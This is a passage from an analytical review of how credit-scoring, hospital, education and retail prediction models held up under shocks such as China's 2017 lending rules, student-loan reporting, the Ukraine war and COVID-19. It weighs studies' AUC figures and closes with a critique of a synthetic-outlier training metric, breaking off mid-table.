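Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs*, report that a machine-learning model withstood a shock better than a traditional one. The paper appeared during the pandemic but studies an earlier shock, a regulatory change. On 17 November 2017, China's central bank published draft rules to restrict shadow banking (lending outside the ordinary banking system). Credit growth fell by 4 percentage points over the following year, and small firms were among the hardest hit.

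Huang and colleagues compared two models using data on 1.8 million loans that MYbank, an online bank affiliated with the e-commerce company Alibaba, made to very small businesses between March and August 2017. The first was a traditional scorecard with 32 features, such as property ownership and credit history with MYbank. The second was a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, which also used 44 features from the records of Alibaba and its payment affiliate Ant, such as sales, payments and customer ratings. They trained both models on loans from March to May and tested them on loans from July and August. The scorecard had an AUC of 0.72 and the random forest 0.84.

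They then compared the approaches in the two months before the shock and the two months after it. The random forest's lead in AUC grew from 0.11 to 0.14, and they conclude that it is more robust than the scorecard. That is a reasonable conclusion, but they report only the difference between the two AUCs. The random forest could have stayed at 0.84 while the scorecard fell from 0.73 to 0.70, or both could just as easily have deteriorated, the random forest to 0.79 and the scorecard to 0.65.

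The test was also fairly mild, as the share of bad loans at MYbank rose only from 1.23% to 1.30%. All the loans were made before the announcement, so the models did not have to assess new applicants who came because of the shock. One of the researchers worked for Ant's research institute, and outsiders cannot check the result because the data are confidential. Huang and colleagues say the approach has not been tested under other kinds of financial shock.

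Their one figure for the pandemic is MYbank's share of bad loans, which rose from around 1% but stayed below 2%. This is far below the delinquency rate of over 20% in Bao and Huang's study, but the measures differ. Bao and Huang count all borrowers who broke a repayment commitment, whereas a bank usually classifies a loan as bad only after a longer delay. MYbank's loans were also unusually small, averaging 2,600 yuan, and mostly short. Shop owners who failed to repay risked a lower rating on the platform where they sold their goods. MYbank could also renegotiate large numbers of loans quickly, which may have kept some from being counted as bad.

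A lender can have a low share of bad loans even if its model predicts them poorly. If MYbank's model kept predicting 1% while the actual share approached 2%, it underestimated bad loans by almost half. The bank could absorb the error because its losses were small to begin with. Still, its experience is a good reason not to assume that automated lending normally collapses in a crisis, as US platform lending did.

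### How strong is the case for failure?

The evidence of model failure is strongest for loss forecasts that rely on unemployment. Fritsch and Prescott compared predictions with outcomes in both recessions, using the same data source, and found the same weakness in each. In US car lending, models with pre-pandemic parameters predicted a wave of defaults that didn't come. This is contrary to the common picture of a crisis, in which models fail to predict the defaults that occur.

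The evidence that models became worse at ranking borrowers is less direct. It comes mainly from the interest rates in China and the comparison of software with staff in the United States, and in both cases something other than the model could explain part of the result. None of these studies gives the AUC of a lender's own model before and during the pandemic. Some rankings probably got worse, because the shutdown affected some jobs more than others, but how much worse is unknown.

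Model failure is a plausible explanation of the collapse among the US small-business lenders, but lack of money is at least as plausible. Some applicants on the platform whom one lender turned down in March 2020 received offers from a stricter lender, and those who accepted have since repaid or defaulted. Comparing these outcomes with the predictions of the first lender's old model would show whether the model had become unreliable by the time that lender stopped lending.

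## What do policy changes and armed conflicts do to credit models?

China's 2017 lending rules raised borrowers' risk without changing their loan records. When missed student-loan payments returned to US credit reports in 2025, they changed borrowers' records more than their risk, because the borrowers had already missed those payments. The war in Ukraine changed both borrowers' records and their risk.

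### China's rules on shadow banking

Huang and colleagues' study of MYbank covered the same Chinese rules, but it reported only the gap between two models, so it doesn't show whether both deteriorated. In *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019) tracked each model separately at an unnamed Chinese fintech lender. They followed repayments until October 2018 on about 344,000 personal loans made between May and September 2017. About 80% of the loans ran for a year or less, and 22% ended in default.

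The draft rules of 17 November 2017 stopped financial institutions from channelling investors' money to lenders like this one, and capped annual interest, including fees, at 36%. Strict measures on online micro-lending followed on 1 December. Gambacorta and colleagues describe the rules as largely unexpected, but they left out loans made in October in case the firm had anticipated the rules, and because it had changed how it calculated its credit score that month.

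The default rate had risen by 3 percentage points by the end of December, and it returned to its old level within a year. Many small traders had relied on renewing their loans, and lenders suddenly stopped renewing them for risky borrowers. Some borrowers may also have defaulted on purpose, the kind of response to policy that the Lucas critique describes. Borrowers paying more than 36% interest had the strongest reason to do so, since they could not renew on the same terms. But their defaults followed much the same path as everyone else's, so deliberate default probably explains little of the rise.

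The study compares three ways of ranking the borrowers:

| Model | Features | AUC, whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's machine-learning score | 20, from card records, phone use and online shopping | 0.639 |
| Logistic regression, bank data | 13, from card records | 0.594 |
| Logistic regression, all data | The same 20 as the score | 0.607 |

None of these is a strong model.

Before the rules, the machine-learning score and the all-data regression ranked borrowers about equally well, and both did better than the regression on bank data. Afterwards all three ranked borrowers less well, though the machine-learning score's ranking worsened least. Gambacorta and colleagues show the monthly values only in a chart whose scale runs from 0.53 to 0.65, so no model can have lost more than 0.12.

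The bank-data regression had predicted a median default risk of 24.0% for people who defaulted in October or November, and 23.6% for those who defaulted in December or January. For the all-data regression the median fell from 24.5% to 23.9%, and for the machine-learning score it did not change significantly. The two regressions therefore rated the later defaulters as slightly safer than the earlier ones. With about 30,000 defaults, the difference is clearly more than chance, but half a percentage point would hardly change a lending decision.

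### Was the machine-learning score really steadier?

Two features of the comparison favoured the regressions. First, Gambacorta and colleagues tested the regressions on the same loans they had fitted them to, with outcomes up to October 2018, so the fitting data included defaults that came after the rules, while the data behind the firm's score did not. Second, the firm had used its score to decide whom to accept, so the applicants with the worst scores never entered the data. This kind of selection makes any score look weaker than it is, because the accepted applicants have similar scores.

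The comparison favoured the score in other ways. The firm trained it on more data than the regressions had, and its staff may have used their own experience in choosing features and weights. The firm also picked the 20 features, out of more than 300, to suit its own model.

To address the first problem, Gambacorta and colleagues refitted the regressions on 10,000 of the firm's customers from 2015 and 2016 and applied them to the 2017 loans. The score then outperformed the regressions even before the rules, and its lead widened significantly afterwards. This test is fairer to the regressions, but it fits them to even less data, all of it older. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that machine learning copes better with stress because it can capture non-linear relationships. That may be right, but separating the effect of the method from that of the data would require a regression trained on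 as many recent loans as the score.

The AUC of all three models might have fallen that winter even without new rules, because the loans were ageing. The study does not rule this out. Gambacorta and colleagues note that most defaults happen in the first months of a loan. By January 2018 every loan in the sample was at least three months old, so the most obviously risky borrowers had probably defaulted already, leaving a group that was harder to rank. Following loans from the summer of 2016 to the same ages would show how much of the fall is normal. Because ageing affects all three models, it casts more doubt on the size of the fall than on which models did better.

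Even if the ranking of the models is right, it does not show that machine learning withstands shocks in general, because it comes from one firm and one shock that lasted less than a year.

### Worse rankings from unchanged records

The study gives a real example of a shock that DS misses in existing loans. Every feature dates from before 17 November, so DS for these loans would have stayed at zero while defaults rose and the rankings got worse.

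New loans would have given a different and possibly more misleading signal. The firm raised its minimum score when credit conditions deteriorated, so the borrowers it accepted after the rules looked safer than those before. DS would have shown that change but not its direction, and anyone who looked into the cause would have found better applicants, while the lender's losses were coming from loans it had already made.

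The outcomes were more useful here because the default rate had moved by 3 points within about six weeks of the announcement, long before most of the loans had ended. A lender that counts new defaults every month, as well as waiting for final outcomes, can detect a shock of this size quite early.

### US student loans return to credit reports

The US government paused payments on federal student loans in 2020, early in the pandemic. Payments resumed in October 2023, but for another year missed payments did not reach the credit bureaus, the companies that compile credit reports. Lenders first saw missed student loan payments in early 2025.

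The student loan payment pause had already changed what a credit score measured. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that in 2020 the government marked all delinquent student loans as current, except those in default. The median score of the affected borrowers rose from 501 to 575 within a year. A programme in late 2022 did the same for defaulted loans, and the median score of those borrowers rose from 564 to 608. *How the Student Loan Payment Pause Affected Borrowers' Credit Access*, from the Boston Fed, calls such improvements "almost mechanical" and finds that they gave borrowers access to more credit.

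By September 2024, borrowers were more than 30 days late on an estimated 15.6% of student-loan balances, a higher share than before the pandemic, but almost none of this appeared on credit reports. In the first quarter of 2025, the reported share of balances at least 90 days late jumped from below 1% to nearly 8%, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025). Credit reports newly listed about 5.6 million borrowers as delinquent, and the credit scores of more than 2.2 million of them fell by over 100 points.

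The two posts allow a comparison with the years before the pause:

| Score before the missed payment appeared | Average change, 2016–2019 | Average change, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 620 | −87 | −74 |
| 620 to 719 | −143 to −165 | −140 |
| 720 or above | −165 to −171 | −177 |

So the scoring formula penalised a missed student-loan payment about as heavily as before the pandemic. That is correct only if a missed payment still predicts as much about a borrower's other debts as it did then.

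Most of this change did not show up in averages. FICO (2026), the company behind the standard US credit score, reports that its national average fell only from 716 to 714 between October 2024 and October 2025. Among people with car loans, the share scoring below 620, the usual limit for subprime, rose by nearly one percentage point in a quarter. If a lender recorded scores only as above or below that limit, the total variation distance between the distributions before and after that rise would be about 0.01. The most important feature had changed completely for millions of applicants, but a measure averaged over a whole table would barely register it.

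### Did the scores predict worse?

The evidence has to cover both the pause, when credit scores left out missed student loan payments, and the period since scores began including them again. For the pause, Cox Automotive's *End of Student Loan Relief Reshapes Auto Lending* argues that credit scores at signing became less predictive of how car loans would perform. Subprime borrowers took out 15% of new-car loans in 2019 and only 6% at the low point in 2023. With fewer weak borrowers, serious delinquencies should have fallen, but they were historically high. This could be because risky borrowers had inflated scores or, more simply, because higher car prices and interest rates made loans harder to repay at any score.

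FICO has a more direct measure, the share of accounts in each score group that fall 90 days behind in the year after scoring. Its latest figures use scores from October 2024, which still left out missed student-loan payments. Car-loan delinquency was flat or lower among people scoring below 620 and higher among those above. Missed student-loan payments hidden from the scores of people in the upper groups would produce this pattern. But delinquency on credit cards and personal loans fell in every score group, so the problem did not extend to all types of loan. The figures end in October 2025, too early to show a full year of outcomes for scores that include the missed student-loan payments.

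A FICO executive interviewed by Cox Automotive says that many people whose scores have fallen below the subprime limit since the return are still paying their car loans on time. Borrowers are four times as likely to fall behind on student loans as on car loans. FICO adds that many had not made a student-loan payment since 2020, or ever, and did not know how to. A missed student-loan payment is therefore a weaker sign of someone's finances than it was in 2019. Both companies sell services to lenders, and the executive's advice to look "beneath the score" is partly a sales pitch, but the reasoning is plausible.

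Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) looks at the 3.6 million borrowers who defaulted on their student loans, which takes 270 days of missed payments. Nearly 40% of those with a car loan are behind on it, and 56% of those with a credit card are behind on that. For this group, the missed student loan payments that returned to credit records were clearly informative. But these borrowers are the worst cases. Their average credit score was already 567 before the missed payments appeared, so most lenders would have treated them as risky anyway.

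Better information can still make a model less well calibrated. Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers, and 50 of them drop into the subprime group when old missed payments reappear. Five of those 50 will fall behind on their car loans.

| | Subprime: behind on car loan | Others: behind on car loan | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the records return | 40 of 200 (20%) | 24 of 800 (3%) | 0.73 |
| After the records return | 45 of 250 (18%) | 19 of 750 (2.5%) | 0.74 |

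The delinquency rate falls in both groups even though the same 64 borrowers fall behind either way. The ranking improves slightly, because the 50 are riskier than the average borrower. But a lender that still assumes rates of 20% and 3% now expects 72 or 73 delinquencies, and it turns away or overcharges 45 people who would have paid. The FICO executive describes a real case in which the delinquency rate of subprime car borrowers with student loans fell by about five points only because more people counted as subprime.

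### Lending in wartime Ukraine

Very few studies have directly measured how credit models perform during a war. In *An Application of Credit Scoring Under the Stress of Military Conflict*, Osipenko (2025) uses repeated surveys of Ukrainian banks to compare models for credit cards, cash loans, small businesses and corporations. All of the models ranked borrowers less accurately immediately after the war began, and some later partly recovered. The population stability index reached 0.3 to 0.4 in some cases, a substantial change by the usual rule of thumb.

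Features that had marked safe borrowers before the war, such as a good credit history, a profitable business and a location in a developed region, lost their predictive power. One reason is that war damage to collateral reduced companies' ability to borrow and caused more of them to default, as Shpak, Earle and colleagues (2023) found in *Collateral Damage*. They combined supervisory records with a survey of banks on the location and condition of companies' collateral between February and November 2022. A model trained in peacetime would not have learned to distinguish two equally profitable factories by their distance from a future front line.

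Osipenko found that records of current transactions held up best. This makes sense, since last week's payments reflect what the war has done to a business and a three-year credit history mostly does not. Models with payment and shopping data also did relatively well in the Chinese results, but the lender had recorded those data before the shock, so how current they were can't explain that result.

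Osipenko also reports a correlation of 0.8 between AUC and the rise in the default rate. The correlation is presumably negative, despite the missing minus sign, because Osipenko writes that higher default rates went with lower accuracy. If so, the war changed which borrowers defaulted, since label shift alone would have left AUC unchanged, and a bank could not have repaired its model by raising every prediction in proportion.

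Osipenko gives no AUC values and does not say how many banks took part, so it is unknown how far accuracy fell. The partial recovery is also hard to interpret. Osipenko suggests that banks may have rebuilt their models or changed how they made decisions, in which case the old models did not recover.

Banks also became much stricter, and many suspended lending. Some new business loans therefore performed better than loans from before the war, but Osipenko warns that this may not reflect risk in the wider market. A model is also hard to test when few loans default. With 20 defaults among 1,000 loans, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.07, so a bank could easily mistake random variation for a collapse or recovery in the model's performance.

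The losses are better documented. The National Bank of Ukraine's *Financial Stability Report* (2022) states that by December banks had set aside reserves equal to about 11% of the loans that were performing when the invasion began, and it estimates total actual and potential losses at around 20% of those loans. No peacetime model would have predicted losses close to this size, but the figures don't show whether the models still ranked borrowers correctly.

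### Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan

The two datasets that Varshavskiy and colleagues label "armed conflict" add very little evidence. The loan data are private, and the paper doesn't explain the split date or report an AUC for either country. It reports only a composite called Stabilization Uplift, which compares a model trained partly on artificial data with the same kind of model trained on real data alone.

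Some information about AUC can still be recovered from the formula. If d is the AUC of the partly artificial model after the shock minus its AUC before, the uplift can never exceed

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−100d)) × (1 − |d| ÷ (1 + ln(1 + DS)))

When d is zero, this limit is 0.5. A higher uplift is possible only if the model ranked borrowers better after the conflict date than before it (leaving aside AUC values below 0.5, which the method flips). The best result for Kazakhstan is an uplift of 0.83, from a neural network called TabPFN, which is possible only if its AUC rose by at least 0.017 after the supposed shock. The model trained only on real data may have deteriorated, but we can't tell from the uplift.

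The results for Azerbaijan do not match the formula. With the paper's coefficients and a DS of 0.18, the limit peaks at about 0.95, when AUC rises by nearly 0.05, but Varshavskiy and colleagues report uplifts as high as 0.998. Either the calculation differed from the published formula or the table contains errors, and outsiders cannot tell which without the data or the AUC values.

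## What happened to models in hospitals, schools and retail?

Hospitals and shops learn outcomes far sooner than lenders do. A hospital knows within hours whether it admitted an emergency patient and usually within weeks whether a surgical patient died, and a grocery service knows the same day whether an item was on the shelf. Researchers could therefore check predictions from the first weeks of the pandemic against what happened. The studies of COVID-19 lending did not do this for any lender's own model. Forbearance also changed what counted as a missed payment, whereas the definition of a death in hospital stayed the same.

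### Deaths after surgery

*Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) used records from a German university hospital to predict which patients would die in hospital after an operation. The researchers used software that automatically tries many kinds of model and settings to train 269 models on 102,666 cases from June 2014 to December 2019. They tested the models on 4,802 patients from January to March 2020 and on 2,251 patients from April and May, during the first wave of COVID-19. About 1% of patients died in both test periods, so a change in the death rate can't explain a change in performance.

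Besides the AUC, they report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and the AUPR averages it over stricter and looser rules for flagging. Random guessing would give an AUPR of about 0.01 here.

| Kind of model (number built) | AUC before | AUC, first wave | Change | AUPR before | AUPR, first wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
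| Logistic regression (1) | 0.94 | 0.90 | −4% | 0.19 | 0.08 | −58% |
| Random forest (2) | 0.90 | 0.85 | −5% | 0.09 | 0.07 | −26% |
| Gradient-boosted trees (32) | 0.86 | 0.81 | −6% | 0.19 | 0.07 | −60% |
| XGBoost (198) | 0.93 | 0.88 | −5% | 0.24 | 0.07 | −72% |
| Neural network (22) | 0.90 | 0.84 | −6% | 0.14 | 0.05 | −62% |
| Stacked ensemble (14) | 0.95 | 0.91 | −5% | 0.26 | 0.09 | −66% |
| All (269) | 0.92 | 0.87 | −6% | 0.22 | 0.07 | −69% |

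Gradient-boosted trees are an ensemble in which each new tree corrects errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost is a popular version. A stacked ensemble combines the predictions of several models.

Every kind of model got worse, with a similar drop in AUC. An AUC of 0.87 still looks respectable, but the AUPR suggests that doctors would have noticed the difference. Very roughly, one in four or five flagged patients died in the period before the pandemic, compared with one in fourteen during the first wave. A ward that gave flagged patients extra care would therefore have given a much larger share of that care to people who were going to survive.

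These figures are uncertain because only 22 of the pandemic patients died. The study's low p-values come from comparing each model's score before and during the first wave, but all 198 XGBoost models were ranking the same 22 deaths, so their agreement is weak evidence of what would have happened with other patients. A single death at the top of a model's ranking adds 1/22, or 0.045, to the AUPR, which is more than half of the 0.07 that most models reached. An earlier study of the same pandemic patients, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023), gives margins of error that reflect the small number of deaths. Its XGBoost model fell from 0.951 to 0.914, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.871 to 0.957 for the second figure. The model probably did get worse, but chance could account for much of the drop.

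Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried three changes to the training that a hospital could have made before the pandemic, but none prevented the loss.

The first change was to discount old data, which the paper describes as multiplying patients' feature values by a factor that rose from almost 0 in 2014 to 1 at the end of 2019. This is odd, because a 60-year-old treated halfway through the period would be recorded as 30. The usual method keeps the values and gives old cases less influence on the model, so this result is little evidence of how well the usual method would work. The second change was to train only on the 11,161 cases from the last six months of 2019. Those models were slightly worse even before the pandemic, because they had fewer deaths to learn from, and they deteriorated as well. This is to be expected with a sudden shock, because the newest of these cases contained no more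 information about it than the oldest. The third change put all numeric features on a common scale, which makes little difference to tree models because they only compare values with thresholds.

The cause of the failure is harder to establish. Kagerbauer and colleagues think covariate shift is the most likely cause, since many features had a different distribution in the first wave. But some of that difference predated the pandemic. Patients with severe systemic disease made up 19.6% of the rated cases in the training data and 26.2% in the first wave, but their share was already 25.2% in January to March 2020, when the models still worked well. The researchers also see signs of concept shift, because the models that did best in the first wave relied on different features from those that did best before it. With hundreds of models and only 22 deaths, some of those models probably did best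 by chance.

### Emergency admissions

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) studied emergency department visits at Southampton General Hospital in England. They trained an XGBoost model to predict, when a patient arrives, whether the hospital will admit or discharge them. Its features include age, main complaint, vital signs, medical history and how the patient got there. They trained it on 40,309 visits and tested it on the next 37,367, then on 4,726 visits between the start of the national lockdown in late March 2020 and the end of April.

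The AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.826. This loss is small but well established, because the confidence intervals (0.852 to 0.859 and 0.814 to 0.837) don't overlap. The drop came after the patients had changed. In the first weeks of March, fewer people were walking in with minor wounds and the average patient was older, but the weekly AUC had not yet fallen by more than chance would explain.

Average precision rose during the same weeks, because a larger share of the patients who still came needed a bed. An invented example shows how a worse model can have better precision:

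| | Before | Lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients later admitted | 300 | 440 |
| Of these, flagged | 225 (75%) | 330 (75%) |
| Patients later discharged | 700 | 560 |
| Of these, flagged | 140 (20%) | 140 (25%) |
| Precision | 62% | 70% |

The model has become worse at recognising patients who can go home, yet a flagged patient is now more likely to need admission. Duckworth and colleagues found the same pattern. When they set the model to catch 75% of admissions in both periods, it raised false alarms for a larger share of discharged patients during the lockdown. Its precision still rose, so a hospital that monitored only precision would have concluded that the model had improved.

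Admission, unlike death, is also a decision by hospital staff. If doctors changed their rules about whom to admit, a patient in the same condition could have a different outcome. The researchers could not tell how much of the loss came from such changes and how much from a different mix of patients.

### Sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan switched off the alerts of a widely used Epic model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses complained of too many alerts. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts that the model, made by the health-records company Epic, would have produced at hospitals in four health systems, allowing at most one per patient per day.

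Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after, it flagged 1,363 of 6,634, or 21%. Part of the rise in the percentage came from having fewer patients, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. If everyone who stayed away had been too healthy to trigger an alert, the model would still have flagged 953 patients a day, or 14% of those remaining. The other 410 alerts a day, an increase of 43%, must have come from sicker patients or a less accurate model.

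A rise in alerts could mean that more patients have sepsis or that the model is flagging more patients who don't. Suppose the model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 5% of everyone else. If 5% of patients have sepsis, it flags about 9% of all patients. That figure would rise to 21% if the share of patients with sepsis rose to 21%. The model would be as accurate as before, and four out of five alerts would be correct. The figure would also rise to 21% if the share with sepsis stayed at 5% but the model started to flag 18% of everyone else. Four out of five alerts would then be false.

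Wong and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, and they note that more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Many alerts may therefore have correctly reflected how ill the patient was. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, states that demographic shifts had triggered "spurious alerts" at Michigan, but the alert counts cannot establish this. Switching the alerts off may still have been sensible, because nurses have limited time even for correct alerts, and the procedures that follow an alert are designed for bacterial infections.

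### Did the damage last?

Andonov and colleagues followed the German hospital until October 2021. Their XGBoost model's AUC recovered without retraining, from 0.914 in the first wave to 0.931 that summer and 0.944 in the second wave, close to its original 0.951. Emergencies rose from 18% of cases before the pandemic to 23% in the first wave, then fell to 19% in the second. This suggests that the cancelled operations harmed the model's performance more than the virus itself did. The neural network's AUC varied more, between 0.899 and 0.958, with no clear trend.

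Andonov and colleagues also retrained both models with the first-wave patients included, and the new versions did worse than the old ones in the following months. In the summer of 2020, XGBoost scored 0.907 instead of 0.931, and the neural network 0.747 instead of 0.907. They conclude that a hospital should not retrain too early on a change that may pass, a risk Webb and colleagues also describe for a "blip". The advice is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only weakly. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the new training data, and the retrained XGBoost model was already worse on held-out patients from its own training period, at 0.923. The new round of tuning may have produced poorer models.

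Other health models recovered too. *Unraveling the drivers of leptospirosis risk in Thailand using machine learning* reports that the AUC for predicting leptospirosis, a bacterial disease spread through animal urine, was lowest in 2021 and returned to its earlier level in 2022. In *Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model* (2023), two features of a hospital model differed significantly from the training data in 2021 but not in 2023.

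Forecasts of patient numbers recovered less well. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) applies random forests trained before the pandemic to visits after it, using data up to December 2022. Errors were considerably larger than before for every shift except the night shift. A lasting change in the number of visits is enough to make such a forecast inaccurate, while a model that ranks patients by risk can keep working however many arrive. A single year of new data can't show whether the pandemic or slower trends caused the change.

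*Who Became Financially Vulnerable After COVID-19?* (2026) uses survey data to predict which Americans are financially vulnerable to health costs. A model trained and tested on 2019 data had an AUC of 0.863, and one trained and tested on 2021 data had 0.862, so the task had not become harder. The 2019 model scored 0.846 on the 2021 data. The outdated training data therefore lowered its AUC by about 0.016, which is the most a lender or hospital in this position could expect to gain by retraining the same kind of model.

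The US Veterans Health Administration uses a nationwide score to identify patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that the score's performance worsened between 2016 and 2021, with pronounced changes during the pandemic. The combined rate of hospitalisation and death fell, so a smaller share of the flagged patients were hospitalised or died, the reverse of what happened in Southampton. But the score also wrongly flagged a larger share of low-risk patients. Prati and de Faria's result implies that a rarer outcome alone would not have changed that share, so the patients or their risks must have changed in some other way. The agency also uses the score to calculate a measure of the quality of palliative care, so that measure shifted too.

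*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, found that updating a model whenever a monitoring system detected a shift in the data significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic. Retraining during a shock may therefore still help, despite Andonov and colleagues' poor results.

### Students whose habits changed

Schools and universities use models to identify students who may fail, often from their activity on a course website. When teaching moves online, that activity can stop being a useful predictor. In a normal year, a student who logs in every day may be unusually keen, but during a lockdown the same student may only be logging in to attend class.

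Sonnleitner, Madou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of early student performance prediction given concept drift*, compared models on data in which students' study behaviour changed during the COVID-19 period. The timing alone doesn't separate the effect of online teaching from that of other possible changes, such as easier exams. LASSO, a form of linear regression that shrinks the influence of most features and drops many of them, did better than several more complex models. A linear regression with two hand-designed features was more accurate and much less biased than commonly used models with large sets of features.

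This result makes sense because a model with two features has fewer features whose meaning can change. But Sonnleitner and colleagues say complex models can fail because of drift or because they use many features with few students. The second reason applies in any year, so to credit the simple model with resisting the shock, we would want evidence that its lead was smaller before the pandemic.

Varshavskiy and colleagues cite this study to support the claim that financial models are vulnerable to sudden shocks such as COVID-19. But the study is about students, so it supports at most the general point that tabular models can perform worse when behaviour changes.

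### Groceries that were not on the shelf

Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, sends shoppers into other companies' stores, so it needs a model to predict which products they will find. Vanian (2020), in the *Fortune* article *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that a metric for this model fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March, as customers emptied the shelves of toilet paper, hand sanitiser and eggs. By June it had recovered to about 85%.

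People often repeat these numbers as the model's accuracy. *The Silent Problem* (Bennett, Balusu and colleagues, 2022), for example, describes a 93% "accuracy rate" that shrank to 61%. Vanian more loosely describes a metric "used to evaluate how many items are found at a store". That sounds more like what the company calls its found rate, the share of ordered items that shoppers find. Mark Schaaf, Instacart's chief technology officer, describes a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items found in the company's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, which is close to Vanian's figures.

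The found rate depends on which products Instacart offers as well as on how well its model predicts availability. Suppose a store has 60 products that are available 95% of the time and 40 that are available half the time, and customers order all of them equally often. If Instacart offers all 100, shoppers find 77% of the items ordered. If it hides the 40 scarce ones, they find 95%, although the model's predictions are the same. Instacart describes this trade-off in *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, and explains that it can change the cut-off for showing a product without retraining anything. Some of the recovery to 85% may therefore have come from offering fewer products. There is still good reason to think the model itself failed, because Instacart also reports a larger gap between predicted and actual availability, though it doesn't say how large.

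Instacart could respond much faster than a lender because it learned within hours which items were missing from each order, whereas a lender's labels are delayed. This let it shorten the period of data used to train its model. Schaaf reports a change from 30 days to a week or even three days, while Vanian reports a change from several weeks to at most ten days. Instacart also began to update its predictions every hour. However, new products and customers bring codes that no earlier row contains, as in the supply-chain records in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026). This problem is more common in retail than in hospitals.

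### How large was the damage, and how typical?

Four of the health studies give an AUC from before and after the pandemic began.

| Prediction | AUC before | AUC after | Pairs ranked wrongly, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after surgery, average of 269 models | 0.92 | 0.87 | 8, then 13 |
| Emergency admission | 0.856 | 0.826 | 14, then 17 |
| Financial vulnerability to health costs | 0.863 | 0.846 | 14, then 15 |
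| Infection caught in a rehabilitation hospital | about 0.71 | about 0.71 | 29, then 29 |

The losses in AUC run from zero to about 0.05. That is less than one might expect from such an upheaval, and within the limit of 0.12 for the Chinese consumer loans after the 2017 rules. The surgical models lost the most but still had the highest AUCs. Instacart's fall of 32 percentage points can't be compared with these losses because it is a fall in found rate, not AUC. These AUCs also don't measure calibration.

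The last row comes from *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction*, which retrained its model on patients from 2018 and 2019, tested it on patients from 2020 to 2025, and found it stable. The paper is about something else and covers this result in two short paragraphs and a supplement. Stable performance usually gets a brief mention like this or none, whereas a failure can be the subject of a whole paper or a news story. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* notes that little research has examined drift in models for emergency admissions, so most of these models may never have been tested this way.

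Selective publication can exaggerate the damage. Suppose 100 hospitals each test a model and find an average AUC loss of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.03, which is realistic when few patients die. If only hospitals that find a loss above 0.04 publish, about 16 will do so, and their average loss will be 0.056. Companies may instead understate the damage, since they have little reason to announce a failure they haven't repaired. Instacart discussed its own model's failure when it already had improvements to report.

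## Can a model be prepared for a shock, and how should it be repaired afterwards?

A lender can try to prepare a model for a shock by adding invented extreme cases to the training data, in the hope that they resemble the next crisis. Varshavskiy and colleagues tested this idea on the loan data described earlier. After a shock, the lender can correct the model's probabilities, retrain it, adjust it by comparison with earlier crises, or stop using it.

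### Training on artificial extremes

For each dataset, Varshavskiy and colleagues trained two versions of the same kind of model. They trained version A only on real loans made before the shock, and version B on an equal mix of those loans and artificial ones. The artificial loans came from zGAN, a generator that learns to produce rows resembling the real ones. It can also produce outliers, rows with extreme values such as a very weak exchange rate, while roughly preserving the correlations between features.

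They did this for eight kinds of model, with outliers making up 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 50 or 100% of the artificial rows. The 0% version matters because B learns from more rows than A, and the extra rows could change its performance even if none were extreme. They tested all eight shares on the Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Azerbaijan and Lending Club data, but only the 0% version on the Kazakhstan and Jordan data.

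Every artificial loan needs an outcome as well as features, but nobody has seen how a lender's borrowers behave at an exchange rate that has never occurred. Any generator therefore has to base the outcome on loans from before the shock. Artificial outliers might help with covariate shift, but they can't prepare a model for a shock in which waiters with good records lose their jobs.

Some of the outliers that zGAN generates are not extreme. If it produces an impossible value, such as a negative exchange rate, it moves the value towards the centre of the distribution, where it may end up among ordinary loans.

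### What Stabilization Uplift rewards

To compare the two versions, Varshavskiy and colleagues use Stabilization Uplift. Write A₀ and A₁ for the AUC of version A before and after the shock, B₀ and B₁ for the AUC of version B, and SS for each version's Stabilization Score, which penalises any change in AUC. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0. Then:

Uplift = σ(1000 × (B₁ − A₁)) × [σ(100 × (B₁ − B₀)) × s × SS_B − σ(100 × (A₁ − A₀)) × (1 − s) × SS_A]

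where s = σ(1000 × (B₀ − A₀ + B₁ − A₁))

The factor in front of the square brackets is close to 1 if B ranks borrowers better than A after the shock, and s is close to 1 if B is better over the two periods combined. The term σ(100 × (B₁ − B₀)) depends on whether B's own AUC rose or fell. Some invented AUC values, with a DS of 0.2, show how these terms interact:

| Version A, before and after | Version B, before and after | Uplift |
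|---|---|---|
| 0.800, then 0.700 | 0.800, then 0.750 | 0.006 |
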